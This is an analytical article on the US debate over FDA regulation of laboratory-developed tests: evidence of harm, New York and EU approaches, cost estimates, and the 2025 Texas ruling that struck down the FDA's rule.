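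The company replied that leading journals had published studies of its method, that the test had built-in controls to catch interference, and that the process had taken nine years and more than $1 million. It also said that the test had become the standard of care. The FDA answered that much of the nine years was spent on six voluntary consultations before the application, and that the company had declined to do the missing studies while admitting that it could. Neither side showed whether the test was giving patients wrong results. Most of the FDA's evidence from applications is similar, showing that a test lacked adequate validation and so had unknown accuracy, but not that its accuracy was poor.

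In 2016 the FDA learned of a false positive result for long QT syndrome, a disorder of the heart's electrical signals, that led doctors to implant a defibrillator in a healthy person. The device then gave the patient inappropriate shocks, which carried a risk of sudden cardiac death. The FDA also described a genetic test that laboratories offered for predicting heart disease. The agency found no association between the gene (KIF6) and the disease, so the test would have been useless even if it read the gene accurately. Another LDT missed many cases of Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder.

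The FDA had made this kind of argument before. In 2015 it published 20 case studies of LDTs that it said had harmed or might have harmed patients. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society for specialists in genetic and other molecular testing, published a rebuttal arguing that FDA review would not have prevented many of the problems. Whether review would have prevented a problem depends on its cause, so the dispute has to be settled case by case. FDA review would probably have caught the KIF6 test, because reviewers ask for clinical evidence, but it is less likely to help when a technician mixes up two samples. And since the FDA picked the 20 cases because something had gone wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often LDTs cause problems.

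### Applications in New York

New York's premarket review of LDTs shows how often reviewers found problems, which the FDA's list does not. The state's health department told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved as submitted. The reasons included design flaws, inadequate validation data and problems in the testing process that called the results into question. In one case, the department said, an error would have endangered patients.

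This is probably the best evidence that unreviewed LDTs often have problems. The figure covers all original applications, not just those that attracted complaints, and the laboratories knew a reviewer would look at their work. Laboratories that don't expect a review might take less care.

Still, New York's figure measures applications, not harm. A first application can fail because the test is bad or because the laboratory left out data showing that it is good, and many laboratories may have fixed the problem and won approval later. There is also no matching figure for kit manufacturers' first applications, so New York's can't show that laboratories make worse tests than manufacturers. It does suggest that an outside reviewer finds things that laboratories miss or leave undone.

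### Covid-19

The FDA saw more of laboratories' work than usual during the pandemic, because its exemption for LDTs did not cover declared emergencies. Laboratories had to request emergency use authorisation, which has a lower standard of evidence than ordinary review. Of the first 125 requests from laboratories for molecular Covid-19 tests, 82, or about two-thirds, had problems with the test's design or validation.

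Some of the problems were large. One laboratory had validated its test so poorly that the performance differed by a factor of 400 when it redid the work correctly, and it took the test off the market. A laboratory at an academic medical centre had checked its test on only 12 positive samples and detected them all. The FDA asked it to try 12 more, and the test found 71 percent of the positives over both rounds, so it caught only about 5 of the second 12. The laboratory withdrew its application. Other laboratories were already using their tests on patients when they applied, and sent no validation data. The FDA was particularly struck that these failures involved the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a well-understood technique.

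Laboratories argued that early 2020 did not reflect their normal work, because they had faced sudden demands to expand testing, constant shortages of chemicals and broken supply chains. One commenter from an academic medical centre admitted that nobody there or at similar centres had submitted the data they would usually consider sufficient. They had sent the minimum needed to get the FDA's feedback on what to do next. The agency replied that its conversations with laboratories had shown that many were unfamiliar with proper validation in general, and that they were offering the unvalidated tests to the public in the meantime.

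The laboratories' explanation may account for some thin applications, but not for the test that missed most of the second batch of samples. However, the FDA acknowledged finding similar problems in Covid-19 tests from other manufacturers. So the 82 requests are good evidence that someone needs to check new tests, and weaker evidence that laboratories make worse tests than companies do.

Critics also accused the FDA of slowing down testing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2020 the only authorised test came from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and many of the kits it sent to state laboratories did not work properly. Other laboratories could not use their own tests without FDA authorisation until 29 February, when the FDA let certified laboratories start testing while they prepared their authorisation requests. Commenters on the 2024 rule also blamed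 the FDA for delaying home tests, and saw its long review times as a sign that it could not cope with reviewing LDTs in general.

The FDA denied that it had unnecessarily delayed any test backed by adequate evidence. It had published a template for requests in January 2020, spoken to 100 manufacturers by the end of February and authorised some early tests within a day of receiving complete data. It admitted that a backlog built up later, but said that many manufacturers could offer their tests while they waited. This does not fully answer the complaint that in February, while the virus was spreading, laboratories that had developed tests could not yet use them. The authorisation requirement delayed useful tests in the first weeks of the outbreak and later exposed bad ones.

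### Theranos and a faulty lead test

The most famous failure involving LDTs was at Theranos, a California company that claimed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It began testing the public in 2013, largely through pharmacies in Arizona. Because it ran the tests in its own certified laboratories, it could offer nearly all of them without FDA review.

In October 2015 the journalist John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Theranos was using its own device for only a small share of its tests, and that some employees doubted the device's accuracy. His sources included former employees, one of whom had also written to CMS. CMS inspectors then found serious problems at the company's California laboratory. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its device, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's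 founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but not patients.

Both sides can cite the Theranos case. CMS had the power to close the laboratory, so the existing system eventually worked, but only after insiders had taken risks to speak out and many patients had received unreliable results. FDA review would at least have forced Theranos to submit data on each test before offering it. It's unclear how far the case applies to ordinary laboratories, because most of them aren't run by people trying to deceive investors.

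FDA review can also fail, especially when a company hides evidence. Magellan Diagnostics sold blood lead tests, which doctors use to find children at risk of brain damage, and the FDA had cleared them based on data from the company. In May 2017 the FDA warned that the tests could give falsely low results on blood drawn from a vein. According to federal prosecutors, Magellan had known about the malfunction in one of its devices since 2013, when it was still applying for clearance, and had not told the FDA. In 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges.

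### Why nobody counted the harm

A wrong test result appears in statistics only if a doctor or patient notices that it was wrong, which is difficult when a false negative looks like a disease that developed later. They must then trace the error to the test rather than to a mislabelled tube or the patient's condition, and someone must report it. Someone must also compare that report with others, because a single odd result at one laboratory could have many explanations.

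The FDA's system for test kits covers the last two steps. The exemption removed both steps for LDTs, and under CLIA each laboratory generally investigates its own complaints. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2021), a research and policy organisation, found that no database covers all LDTs and that CMS has limited insight into whether these tests have harmed patients.

The interference from biotin supplements, mentioned earlier, shows how much difference this makes. Many tests use biotin (vitamin B7) to capture the protein they measure. If a patient takes high-dose supplements, the extra biotin in the blood competes with the biotin in the test and can make the result too high or too low. One affected test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, so a falsely low reading can lead them to send home someone who is having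 one.

The FDA warned the public about biotin in 2017. A University of Utah summary of the agency's alerts mentions one death linked to a falsely low troponin result. The FDA later said that some developers had fixed their tests but others had not, and that it was still receiving reports of falsely low troponin results.

Review before sale had not prevented the biotin problem in test kits. The problem came to light because injuries had to be reported after sale, a requirement the FDA did not enforce for LDTs. In 2024 the agency said that laboratories might still be offering tests with the problem, but it had no way to find out.

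This makes the small number of known cases hard to interpret. Some commenters on the rule said there was no evidence of problems with LDTs, and one cited a 2022 opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* claiming that no reported lawsuit had been filed against a laboratory over an LDT result. The FDA replied with a list of lawsuits, but it described them as suits about false or misleading claims for tests, which did little to answer a point about wrong results. A better answer would have been that if patients rarely learn that a test was wrong, we should expect few lawsuits whether the tests are good or bad.

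The same gap in the evidence limits the FDA's argument. The agency wrote that the known problems probably did not reflect the full scale of the harm. That is plausible, since missing reports can only make a count too low. But without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether the true figure is twice the known number or a thousand times it, or whether the exemption is hiding harm or causing very little.

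Some commenters proposed that the FDA first require laboratories to list their tests and report injuries, then use the results to decide whether premarket review was necessary. The FDA refused to wait, arguing that more precise numbers would not change its basic concerns and that the number of tests, and the risk to patients, would grow in the meantime. When commenters asked for several high-quality studies showing that errors were widespread and dangerous, the FDA replied that the law did not require them. It cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision that lets agencies make a reasonable prediction from the evidence they have.

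This was an awkward position after almost fifty years. The evidence was missing largely because the FDA had chosen not to collect it. The agency could have required reporting alone long before it tried to impose premarket review. The 2024 rule would have required injury reports first, but the court struck it down before any were due.

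## What were the arguments for leaving laboratories exempt?

Laboratories pointed to the lack of proven harm and also argued that FDA review would hurt patients, because laboratories would drop useful tests, update others too slowly and develop fewer new ones. ACLA, the trade body that later sued over the rule, called the FDA's device powers "ill-suited and rigid" in its *Comments of the American Clinical Laboratory Association on LDT Proposed Rule* (2023) and urged the agency to withdraw its proposal.

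### Tests that kit makers do not sell

A company will usually develop a test kit only if it expects sales to cover its costs, and review adds to those costs. The FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, the economic analysis published with the rule, estimated that a laboratory would spend about $527,000 on a De Novo request, the route for a new kind of low-risk or moderate-risk test. More than half of that would pay for a clinical study. The total comes to about $5 per patient if 100,000 patients take the test, but $527 per patient if only 1,000 do.

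Laboratories therefore serve patients whom kit makers ignore, and not only those with rare diseases. Commenters told the FDA that many manufacturers do not seek approval for all age groups, because children are hard to study and the profits are slim. They pointed to the lack of authorised tests for sexually transmitted infections in children, which doctors need in cases of abuse.

The best figures on how often doctors order LDTs come from one academic hospital system, which Rychert and colleagues studied in 2023. LDTs made up 45 percent of the different tests that its doctors ordered but only 3.9 percent of the orders, as we would expect if laboratories mostly build tests that few patients need. But the figures may not apply to the national laboratory corporations, some of which sell a few LDTs in very large volumes.

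Laboratories also said they might do less testing in-house if the rule went ahead. In a survey by the American Society for Microbiology, more than 80 percent of the laboratories that answered said they would consider dropping LDTs, though the FDA noted that only 88 of the society's 36,000 members had responded. In another survey, 37 of 39 academic pathology departments expected to send more tests to outside laboratories. People who feared the rule were probably the most likely to answer, and both surveys concerned the 2023 proposal, which would have required review of tests already in use.

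The FDA replied that patients gain nothing from access to a test that does not work, and that other manufacturers might replace any tests that disappeared. The second point is weak for rare diseases, because other manufacturers do not want that market. The agency's better answer was to exempt existing tests and hospital tests for unmet needs. The American Hospital Association (AHA) welcomed both exemptions but still expected patients to lose access to innovative tests.

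The exemption for unmet needs left a gap because it applied only within a single healthcare system. One system may have only a handful of patients with a very rare disease, so it makes sense for a single laboratory to take samples from everywhere. Such a laboratory would have needed approval from either the FDA or New York for a new test.

### Keeping up with the science

Laboratories often change their tests, for example to add a newly discovered genetic variant, accept a different type of sample or replace a chemical that has run out. These changes can be urgent, as in antibiotic testing. To report whether a drug will work against a patient's infection, a laboratory compares the amount needed to stop the bacteria growing with a cut-off called a breakpoint, which experts revise as evidence changes. Commenters complained that the FDA was slow to recognise new breakpoints and that makers of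 automated instruments did not have to adopt them, so laboratories had to modify the instruments' tests themselves, which turned those tests into LDTs.

The FDA denied that its breakpoints were out of date and said that manufacturers could get updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out the changes a manufacturer expects to make and how it will check them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Commenters objected that a plan covers only a manufacturer's own tests and only changes it can foresee, so it would not help a laboratory that ran short of a chemical or had to adapt someone else's kit. The FDA agreed that the plans had these limits, but said that other exemptions would cover some of the remaining changes and that it had 30-day and 90-day reviews for certain others.

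The agency also argued that fast changes can make a test worse. It had seen laboratories modify tests to improve them, then find during validation that the new version performed worse. This is a good reason to require validation, but CLIA already requires laboratories to validate their changes, so the case for outside review depends on how often they do it badly.

According to the FDA, voluntary consultations took up much of the nine-year review of the leukaemia test discussed earlier, so other reviews should usually be shorter. But laboratories with no experience of FDA review would probably need consultations too.

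Commenters also doubted that the FDA could cope with the extra work. The agency's own forecast suggests that they had a point about new and high-risk tests:

| Type of application | Yearly average for all devices, 2017–2021 | Extra applications expected each year for LDTs |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket notification | 3,877 | 1,090 |
| Premarket approval | 73 | 103 |
| De Novo request | 66 | 267 |

De Novo requests would have risen to about five times their previous number. The FDA planned to have outside organisations review half of the LDT notifications, and to negotiate higher fees with the industry before premarket review began. It estimated its own extra costs at $121 million a year, of which fees at current levels would cover about a third.

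### How many tests, and at what cost?

Nobody had a list of LDTs, so the FDA estimated their number from New York, where laboratories need state approval for most of them. About 50 of the state's 500 qualified laboratories, or 10 percent, made LDTs. Applying that share to the 11,808 qualified laboratories nationwide gave 1,181 laboratories making LDTs. Those in New York offered an average of 67 each, so the FDA estimated that there were 79,114 LDTs nationwide and put the true number between 39,557 and 158,227.

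The FDA's estimate of 10,013 "new" tests a year includes about 2,400 existing tests that laboratories would change enough to need review. All of these figures depend on New York being typical, which is questionable because its laboratories already face premarket review. If review discourages laboratories from making tests, the rest of the country has more LDTs than the FDA estimated.

The agency estimated that half of LDTs were low-risk tests that would not need premarket review, and the exemption for existing tests removed most of the others. Its estimates of the rule's effects changed a great deal between the proposal and the final version. These are yearly averages over 20 years, with ranges in brackets:

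| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, October 2023 | $31.4 billion ($2.67–86.0 billion) | $5.87 billion ($2.52–19.5 billion) |
| Final rule, May 2024 | $3.51 billion ($0.99–11.1 billion) | $1.29 billion ($0.57–3.56 billion) |

These figures discount future years at 7 percent. At 3 percent, the final estimates are $4.34 billion in benefits and $1.37 billion in costs. ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine, complained that the ranges in the proposal were too wide to offer much insight. The final ranges are narrower but overlap, so the rule's costs could have exceeded its benefits even by the FDA's own estimates. The FDA acknowledged this in September 2025, when it formally removed the rule.

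The LDT Coalition (2023), a group of laboratories opposed to the rule, argued that the FDA had left out whole categories of cost. According to FDA Law Blog's *Ten Words We Won't Miss* (2025), the plaintiffs in the Texas case said that the FDA had understated the costs by several orders of magnitude. That cannot be literally true, because even two orders of magnitude would bring the costs to $129 billion a year, while the FDA estimated the affected laboratories' total revenue at about $20 billion.

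Once the whole policy was in force, premarket review would have made up about $1.5 billion of the $1.65 billion in yearly costs. Reporting injuries and listing tests would have cost about $82 million, or 5 percent. So the argument about burden is strong against premarket review but much weaker against the FDA's other requirements.

The burden would also have been uneven. The FDA estimated that small laboratories were 92 percent of laboratories but made only 24 percent of LDTs. It conceded that the costs might be prohibitive for some of them and that the price of premarket approval made innovation less likely to come from small laboratories.

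### What the benefits depend on

To estimate the benefits, the FDA started with the number of patients and multiplied it by a series of percentages. Heart disease and related conditions made up 78 percent of the total. This is the agency's calculation for them:

| Step | Central figure | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits a year outside New York | 6.46 million | | National data |
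| Share of patients who have a diagnostic test | 62% | | Published study |
| Share of those whose test is an LDT | 10% | 3.9–45% | One hospital system, plus judgement |
| Share of LDTs that the FDA would at first reject | 38% | 22–54% | Covid-19 and New York applications |
| Share of those tests causing an avoidable error | 50% | 25–75% | Assumption |
| Share of patients for whom treatment is affected | 52% | 45–59% | Treatment rates |
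| **Harms avoided each year** | **39,579** | **3,858–427,833** | |

The 50 percent figure is the weakest. The FDA said it lacked systematic data, and it chose a wide range and used the midpoint as its central estimate. The 38 percent figure is also shaky. It is the midpoint between the share of laboratories' Covid-19 requests that had serious problems and the share of New York applications that initially failed, though many of those applications later passed.

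The share of patients tested with LDTs matters just as much. The FDA's proposal used 50 percent, and lowering this to 10 percent cut the estimated benefits by a factor of five. If the FDA had used the 3.9 percent that Rychert and colleagues measured, the central estimate would have fallen to at most $1.4 billion a year, about the same as the costs.

The FDA then needed a dollar value for each harm. It took this from StatinCheck, the KIF6 test mentioned earlier, which a laboratory sold as a way to predict how well patients would respond to statins. About 56,000 people probably got a result suggesting that statins would work especially well for them. The FDA assumed that all of them then took a weaker statin than they should have, losing an average of 0.4 years of life. It valued this loss at about $93,000 a person and used that figure for the average error in heart disease. It had no evidence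 that doctors had prescribed weaker statins to these patients, or that the loss from this mistake was typical.

The analysis also understates the benefits in other ways. The FDA did not count cancer patients who had unnecessary treatment after a false positive, or people who caught an infection from someone with a false negative. It also left out spending on unreliable prenatal screening. Laboratories sold more than 400,000 tests for one group of genetic conditions in 2020, at about $654 each, or roughly $260 million in total.

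The FDA's most important omission was the value of tests that laboratories would stop offering or never develop, and including it would strengthen the laboratories' case. The FDA accepted that such losses could happen. The consumer group CSPI argued in *Laboratory-developed tests final rule* that the FDA's analysis showed benefits greater than costs. The central estimates do show this, by nearly three to one, but they rely on a guess about the harm from bad tests and leave the loss of good ones out of the costs, so they are too uncertain to decide the question either way.

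### What CLIA checks and what it misses

If existing controls already kept LDTs safe, even a cheap FDA programme would add little. ADLM argued that CMS had long been the main federal overseer of laboratory testing and that the FDA had been "at the periphery, at best". The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) made the broader argument to CMS that CLIA, private accreditation and certification of laboratory staff together produce safe and effective testing.

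CLIA and the FDA's rules are good at different things:

| Question | Under CLIA | Under FDA rules for class II and III kits |
|---|---|---|
| Are the laboratory's staff qualified? | Inspectors check | Left to CLIA |
| Is the test running properly today? | Daily controls, which inspectors review | Left to CLIA |
| Does the laboratory get known samples right? | Proficiency testing, where a programme exists | Left to CLIA |
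| Does the test measure its target accurately? | The laboratory decides; inspectors may look later | FDA reviews the evidence before sale |
| Is the design sound? | No separate review | FDA reviews it before sale |
| Does the result predict the disease? | No check | FDA reviews the evidence before sale |
| Who learns about injuries? | The laboratory, which investigates its own complaints | The manufacturer, which must tell the FDA |

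CLIA mainly covers how well a laboratory works, while the FDA's review covers the product. A kit normally gets both kinds of oversight, but an LDT gets only CLIA's.

New York's health department described a case that shows the difference. A laboratory applied to offer a test for cytomegalovirus, which can be dangerous for transplant patients. The test was supposed to detect all four subtypes of the virus, but because of a design flaw it detected only two. Qualified staff could have run the test perfectly, and control samples containing either detectable subtype would have passed. Patients with the other subtypes would have received false negatives until someone noticed the flaw.

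The Association for Molecular Pathology accepts part of this criticism. It asked CMS to change the CLIA regulations to explicitly require laboratories to establish clinical validity. It said the change would put into law what specialists in molecular testing already do. The evidence it would accept ranges from clinical trials to published literature, case histories and "other evidence deemed appropriate", and laboratories would still judge their own evidence.

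Defenders of the exemption also pointed out that a doctor rarely relies on one test, so symptoms and other results may expose an error. The FDA allowed for this in its estimates, but said it had met many healthcare providers who did not understand the limits of tests or consider that a result might be wrong. Insurers provide another control. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* explains that programmes such as MolDx assess clinical validity before agreeing to pay for certain tests. But some insurers wrote to the FDA in support of the rule, which suggests they did not consider this control sufficient.

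### New York reviews tests before use

An outside body can review LDTs before use without treating laboratories as device manufacturers, as New York does. Any laboratory that tests samples from the state's residents needs a state permit, wherever it is located. It also needs state approval for each test that the FDA has not cleared, approved or exempted, though the state does not fully review low-risk tests.

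Since the end of September 2021, the state has approved 46 percent of the applications it reviewed on the first attempt and another 33 percent after the laboratory supplied more information. It could not approve 20 percent after two rounds, though some of these may have passed later. The laboratory with the cytomegalovirus test redesigned it with help from the state's experts, and the new version detected all four subtypes. Reviewers who can help a laboratory fix its test are more useful to patients than reviewers who only accept or reject it.

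Review has not stopped New York's laboratories from developing tests. The FDA calculates that each introduces an average of six LDTs a year. We don't know how many they would introduce without review, so this is evidence against only the strongest predictions of harm to innovation.

It's also unclear how well New York's programme would work for the whole country. The state approves about 200 tests a year from laboratories in the state, while the FDA expected about 1,450 applications a year under its rule. New York also approves tests only for its own residents, so a laboratory that doesn't serve them can skip the process, even if the state has rejected an identical test.

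### The kit makers' complaint

Manufacturers of test kits objected that laboratories could offer similar tests without paying for FDA review. The FDA agreed that most LDTs work the same way as kits and that there was no longer a good reason to treat them differently. It expected equal rules to encourage kit makers to develop new tests.

Laboratories said that their tests encourage companies to develop commercial kits, rather than discouraging them as the FDA believed. Academic hospitals often develop a test when no kit exists, and kit makers then use the hospitals' experience to judge whether there is a market. One commenter called the FDA's theory speculative because the agency had not surveyed manufacturers, and suggested that small markets and the difficulty of finding patients for trials were more likely to discourage them. The FDA conceded that finding patients can be a problem for rare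 infections.

Both accounts could be right about different tests. Competition from LDTs is most likely to discourage a kit maker when the disease is common and the test is profitable. When the disease is rare, there may be no kit for the laboratory to undercut. The complaint is therefore a stronger argument for reviewing high-volume LDTs than for reviewing all of them.

Even the 2024 rule would have met the kit makers' demands only slowly. The FDA estimated that 58 percent of LDTs would still be exempt from premarket review in the fifth year, and 10 percent in the twentieth.

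### Europe's conditional exemption

The EU also exempts in-house tests from most of its rules for diagnostics, but it sets written conditions. Under Article 5(5) of its 2017 regulation, a hospital or other health institution can make and use its own tests if it does not transfer them to another legal entity or produce them on an industrial scale. It must also have a quality management system, meet laboratory standards, publish a declaration about each test and review its experience of using the test on patients.

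Another condition addresses the kit makers' complaint. Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* explains that there must be no equivalent test with a CE mark (which shows that a product meets EU requirements) that would serve the same patients, and that the institution must justify this itself. In 2024 the EU postponed this condition until the end of 2030.

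The limits on scale and transfer keep the exemption close to the small, local testing that the FDA says it had in mind in 1976. They do little to establish whether a test works, because the institution can use it without outside approval. New York, by contrast, reviews the test but does not limit how many patients it can reach.

European laboratories consider even these conditions too strict. According to the *EFLM position statement*, from Europe's federation for laboratory medicine, the move to the new regulation has cost Europe thousands of diagnostic tests, and the limits on in-house tests have been particularly harmful for rare diseases. Some of those losses resulted from delays in certifying commercial kits rather than from Article 5(5). Commenters on the FDA's rule warned that the United States would have similar problems, but the FDA disagreed.

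On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), which would widen the exemption. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) reports that institutions could transfer in-house tests to one another when this was in the public interest, and that the exemption would extend to certain central laboratories. The proposal would also drop the requirement that institutions, such as hospitals, justify using an in-house test when an equivalent certified kit is on the market. These changes were still proposals in June 2026, according to BioMed Alliance's *IH IVD Info sheet* (2026). The law firm Simmons & Simmons expected the EU to adopt them by the second quarter of 2027 at the latest.

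## Why did the court strike the rule down, and who oversees the tests now?

On 31 March 2025, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled that the FDA has no power to regulate LDTs as medical devices. He based the decision on what Congress meant by the word "device", not on how often tests fail or how much review would cost. He concluded that a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform, and that Congress had put such services under CMS.

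### Who sued

The court combined two lawsuits against the rule. ACLA, whose members include Quest Diagnostics, Labcorp and Mayo Clinic Laboratories, filed one with HealthTrackRx, which runs laboratories that test for infectious diseases. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which represents molecular testing specialists, filed the other with Michael Laposata, a clinical pathologist, in another Texas district in August 2024. That case moved to Judge Jordan the next month.

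The consumer group Public Citizen, five cancer organisations and the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024) filed briefs supporting the FDA. A coalition of laboratory groups and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, filed briefs supporting the laboratories.

Both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the parties disagree about the law rather than the facts. The government made its main defence in the FDA's *Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed on 25 October.

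### The court's reading of "device"

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product intended for diagnosing disease is a device if it is an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant or in vitro reagent (a substance for testing samples outside the body). The definition also includes any "other similar or related article", and the components, parts and accessories of all these.

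According to Papagiannopoulos, the judge gave these words their ordinary meaning and found that each refers to a physical object. Earlier court decisions had also read "article" as meaning a material thing. A test that trained staff perform on a patient's sample at a doctor's request did not fit these definitions. The opinion had already defined LDTs as "services," which made this conclusion easier to reach.

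The FDA argued that the chemicals, instruments and other items that work together to produce a result form a "test system", which is itself an apparatus or contrivance. The court thought the FDA had made up a term that blurred the difference between a test kit and a laboratory test. A Covid-19 test kit is a set of articles that a company packages and sells, whereas a laboratory test, in the court's view, is an assortment of tools that staff use "in transient relationships to each other" to provide a service.

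The judge compared laboratory testing to radiology and heart surgery. A radiologist depends on a device, the X-ray machine, but reading the X-ray is a service that the FDA does not regulate. A heart surgeon uses instruments, sutures and perhaps a pacemaker, but that does not make the operation a device. The court reasoned that if the FDA were right about laboratories, almost any medical procedure that uses equipment would count as manufacturing a device, and the agency's power would have no limit.

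### The FDA's answers

The FDA denied that it was trying to regulate a service, distinguishing the design of a test from its performance. In its *Defendants’ Combined Summary Judgment Reply* (2024), the FDA asked the court to imagine a cardiologist who is placing a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) and finds that a defect makes the procedure impossible. The cardiologist is providing a service, but the safety of the stent's design is a separate question. Similarly, the FDA argued, no amount of skill can get a meaningful answer from a test whose result does not predict the disease.

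The agency also argued that a laboratory manufactures a test when it writes the specifications, before it tests any patient. Since 1977, FDA regulations have treated a company as a manufacturer if it sets a device's specifications and someone else assembles it. ACLA replied that this provision covers only a narrow situation.

The FDA added that the laboratories' reading would also keep many kits from being regulated as devices. Most kits do not contain everything a laboratory needs to run the test, so the user has to supply general-purpose instruments or some of the chemicals. If a test system were a device only when all its parts came in one package, most of the systems the FDA has regulated for decades would not be devices. The court avoided this result by treating the kit itself as the device.

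The court's analogies omit the important fact that manufacturers, not the radiologist or the surgeon, made the X-ray machine and the pacemaker, and that the FDA regulates those products. A closer comparison would be a radiologist who builds an X-ray machine and uses it only on the practice's own patients.

Under the statute, licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register, notify the FDA before use or report injuries. The Association for Molecular Pathology wanted this exemption to cover laboratories affiliated with a practitioner, while the FDA said it covers only individuals. On either reading, Congress would hardly have needed the exemption if making something for one's own use kept it from being a device. This supports the FDA's position but does not settle whether a laboratory test is a device.

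The court had a stronger point when it asked exactly what object the FDA wanted to regulate. In the laboratory's own version of the blood-protein test described earlier, the antibody and the machine that reads the result are both objects, but the same machine may run a dozen other tests that day. A written procedure and a decision about which level counts as raised make this one the protein test. The FDA saw these as the design of a physical system, while the court saw them as part of a professional service.

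Under the ruling, the FDA can regulate the antibody and the machine but not the choice of protein or the cut-off, even though those choices largely determine whether a positive result means that the patient is ill. The FDA had warned the court that this would leave it in the "bizarre position" of being able to oversee the parts of a test but not the whole.

The FDA also objected that, under the laboratories' theory, its authority would depend on a company's business model. A company that sold the antibody and instructions in a box would be selling a device, but if it kept the antibody and asked doctors to mail in blood, it would be providing a service, even though patients would get the same results with the same errors. The FDA cited a 1975 Senate report that, it said, showed Congress meant to cover tests offered as "diagnostic services".

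The agency pointed to two other laws that seem to assume it has power over laboratories' own tests. CLIA relaxes some requirements for laboratories that perform only simple tests, including tests that the FDA has approved for home use. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory could meet that condition by buying kits rather than developing its own tests. The other law, which is more persuasive, sets special Medicare payment rules for certain tests offered only by the laboratory that developed them, if the FDA has cleared or approved those tests. Congress would have had little reason to include that condition if the FDA could never review such a test. But a laboratory could apply for review voluntarily, so the provision does not prove that the FDA can require it to apply.

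### What Congress did in 1988

The court also pointed to the order in which Congress passed its laws. Congress passed the food and drug act in 1938, a first law on clinical laboratories in 1967, the Medical Device Amendments in 1976 and CLIA in 1988. The court took this to mean that Congress saw device safety and the accuracy of laboratory testing as separate problems that needed separate solutions.

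When a House committee described the existing regulation of laboratories in 1988, it listed two programmes, the 1967 law and Medicare, and did not mention the FDA. It wrote that CLIA would create a "unified regulatory mechanism". The court reasoned that passing CLIA "makes little sense" if the FDA already had power over laboratories' tests, and that the FDA's theory would leave CLIA "largely, if not entirely, pointless".

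That last step goes too far. A laboratory that uses only FDA-reviewed kits still needs oversight under CLIA, because a good kit can give bad results if staff use it carelessly. CLIA would therefore still have been needed even if the FDA had reviewed every LDT since 1976. The FDA made a similar argument and cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision that puts a "heavy burden" on anyone who claims that one federal law has displaced another.

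The committee's silence about the FDA is better evidence for the laboratories. A committee describing how the government regulated laboratories would probably have mentioned the FDA if its members had thought the agency had a role. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the FDA had told anyone that it had one.

The court dated the FDA's first claim of authority over these tests to 1992, while the agency relied on a 1977 rule that exempted clinical laboratories from registering if they mainly provide a service using devices that others have made. The FDA argued that the exemption would have been unnecessary if a laboratory could never be a manufacturer. That is a fair inference, but it rests on what an exemption implies, and a laboratory director reading the rule in 1977 could easily have concluded that the FDA was leaving laboratories alone. The FDA's statements became explicit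 only in the 1990s. In 1998, for example, it rejected a petition arguing that an in-house test is not a device.

### A profession of lawbreakers

The judge was also troubled by the FDA's reading that LDTs had always been devices. If so, the court wrote, "tens of thousands of professionals" had been breaking the law for decades while running millions of tests a year. Violating the food and drug act can be a crime, and some violations are felonies. The professionals' only protection was an enforcement policy that the FDA said it could withdraw at any time.

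A coalition of laboratory groups had argued this point in its brief, according to AAB, a laboratory association. The FDA had made the point easier to argue by stressing in its own filing that phasing in enforcement did not "alter the fact that it is illegal" to offer a test that does not meet the requirements.

The argument is powerful, but it does not show what "device" means. The court used it only to confirm a conclusion it had already drawn from the text.

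ACLA wanted the judge to go further and apply the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judge declined because the statute was not ambiguous enough. Both sides had said the text was clear, though they disagreed completely about what it meant.

### The end of Chevron deference

The Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than two months after the FDA published its rule. Judges must now decide the best reading of a law for themselves. They may still learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since.

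This is partly why the two sides argued so hard about 1977 and 1992. The FDA said its reading had not changed since soon after the 1976 amendments, so it deserved the court's respect. If the agency first claimed the power in 1992, its view came sixteen years after the amendments, too late to show what Congress intended.

Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under *Chevron*. That is possible, but *Chevron* helped an agency only if the law was ambiguous, and Judge Jordan thought the text was clear. Broad words like "apparatus" and "contrivance" would have given another judge some basis for finding the definition ambiguous, and before June 2024 that judge would probably have deferred to the FDA.

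### Questions the court left open

Because the judge decided that the FDA had no authority, he or she did not need to rule on the laboratories' claim that the rule was arbitrary. So no court has decided whether the FDA's evidence of harm, its wide cost estimates or its exemptions were good enough to justify the policy.

The judge did not formally apply the major questions doctrine either. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, a rule is important enough if it would require private parties to spend billions of dollars. The FDA's own estimates of the rule's yearly cost reached $3.56 billion, so the agency might have lost on this ground too. The FDA argued that the rule concerned only one part of the market for one type of device. It also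 said that none of the failed bills in Congress would have done what the rule did, because each would have created a new system or removed the FDA's role. A remark in the opinion suggests that the judge sympathised with the laboratories on this point, but it had no legal effect.

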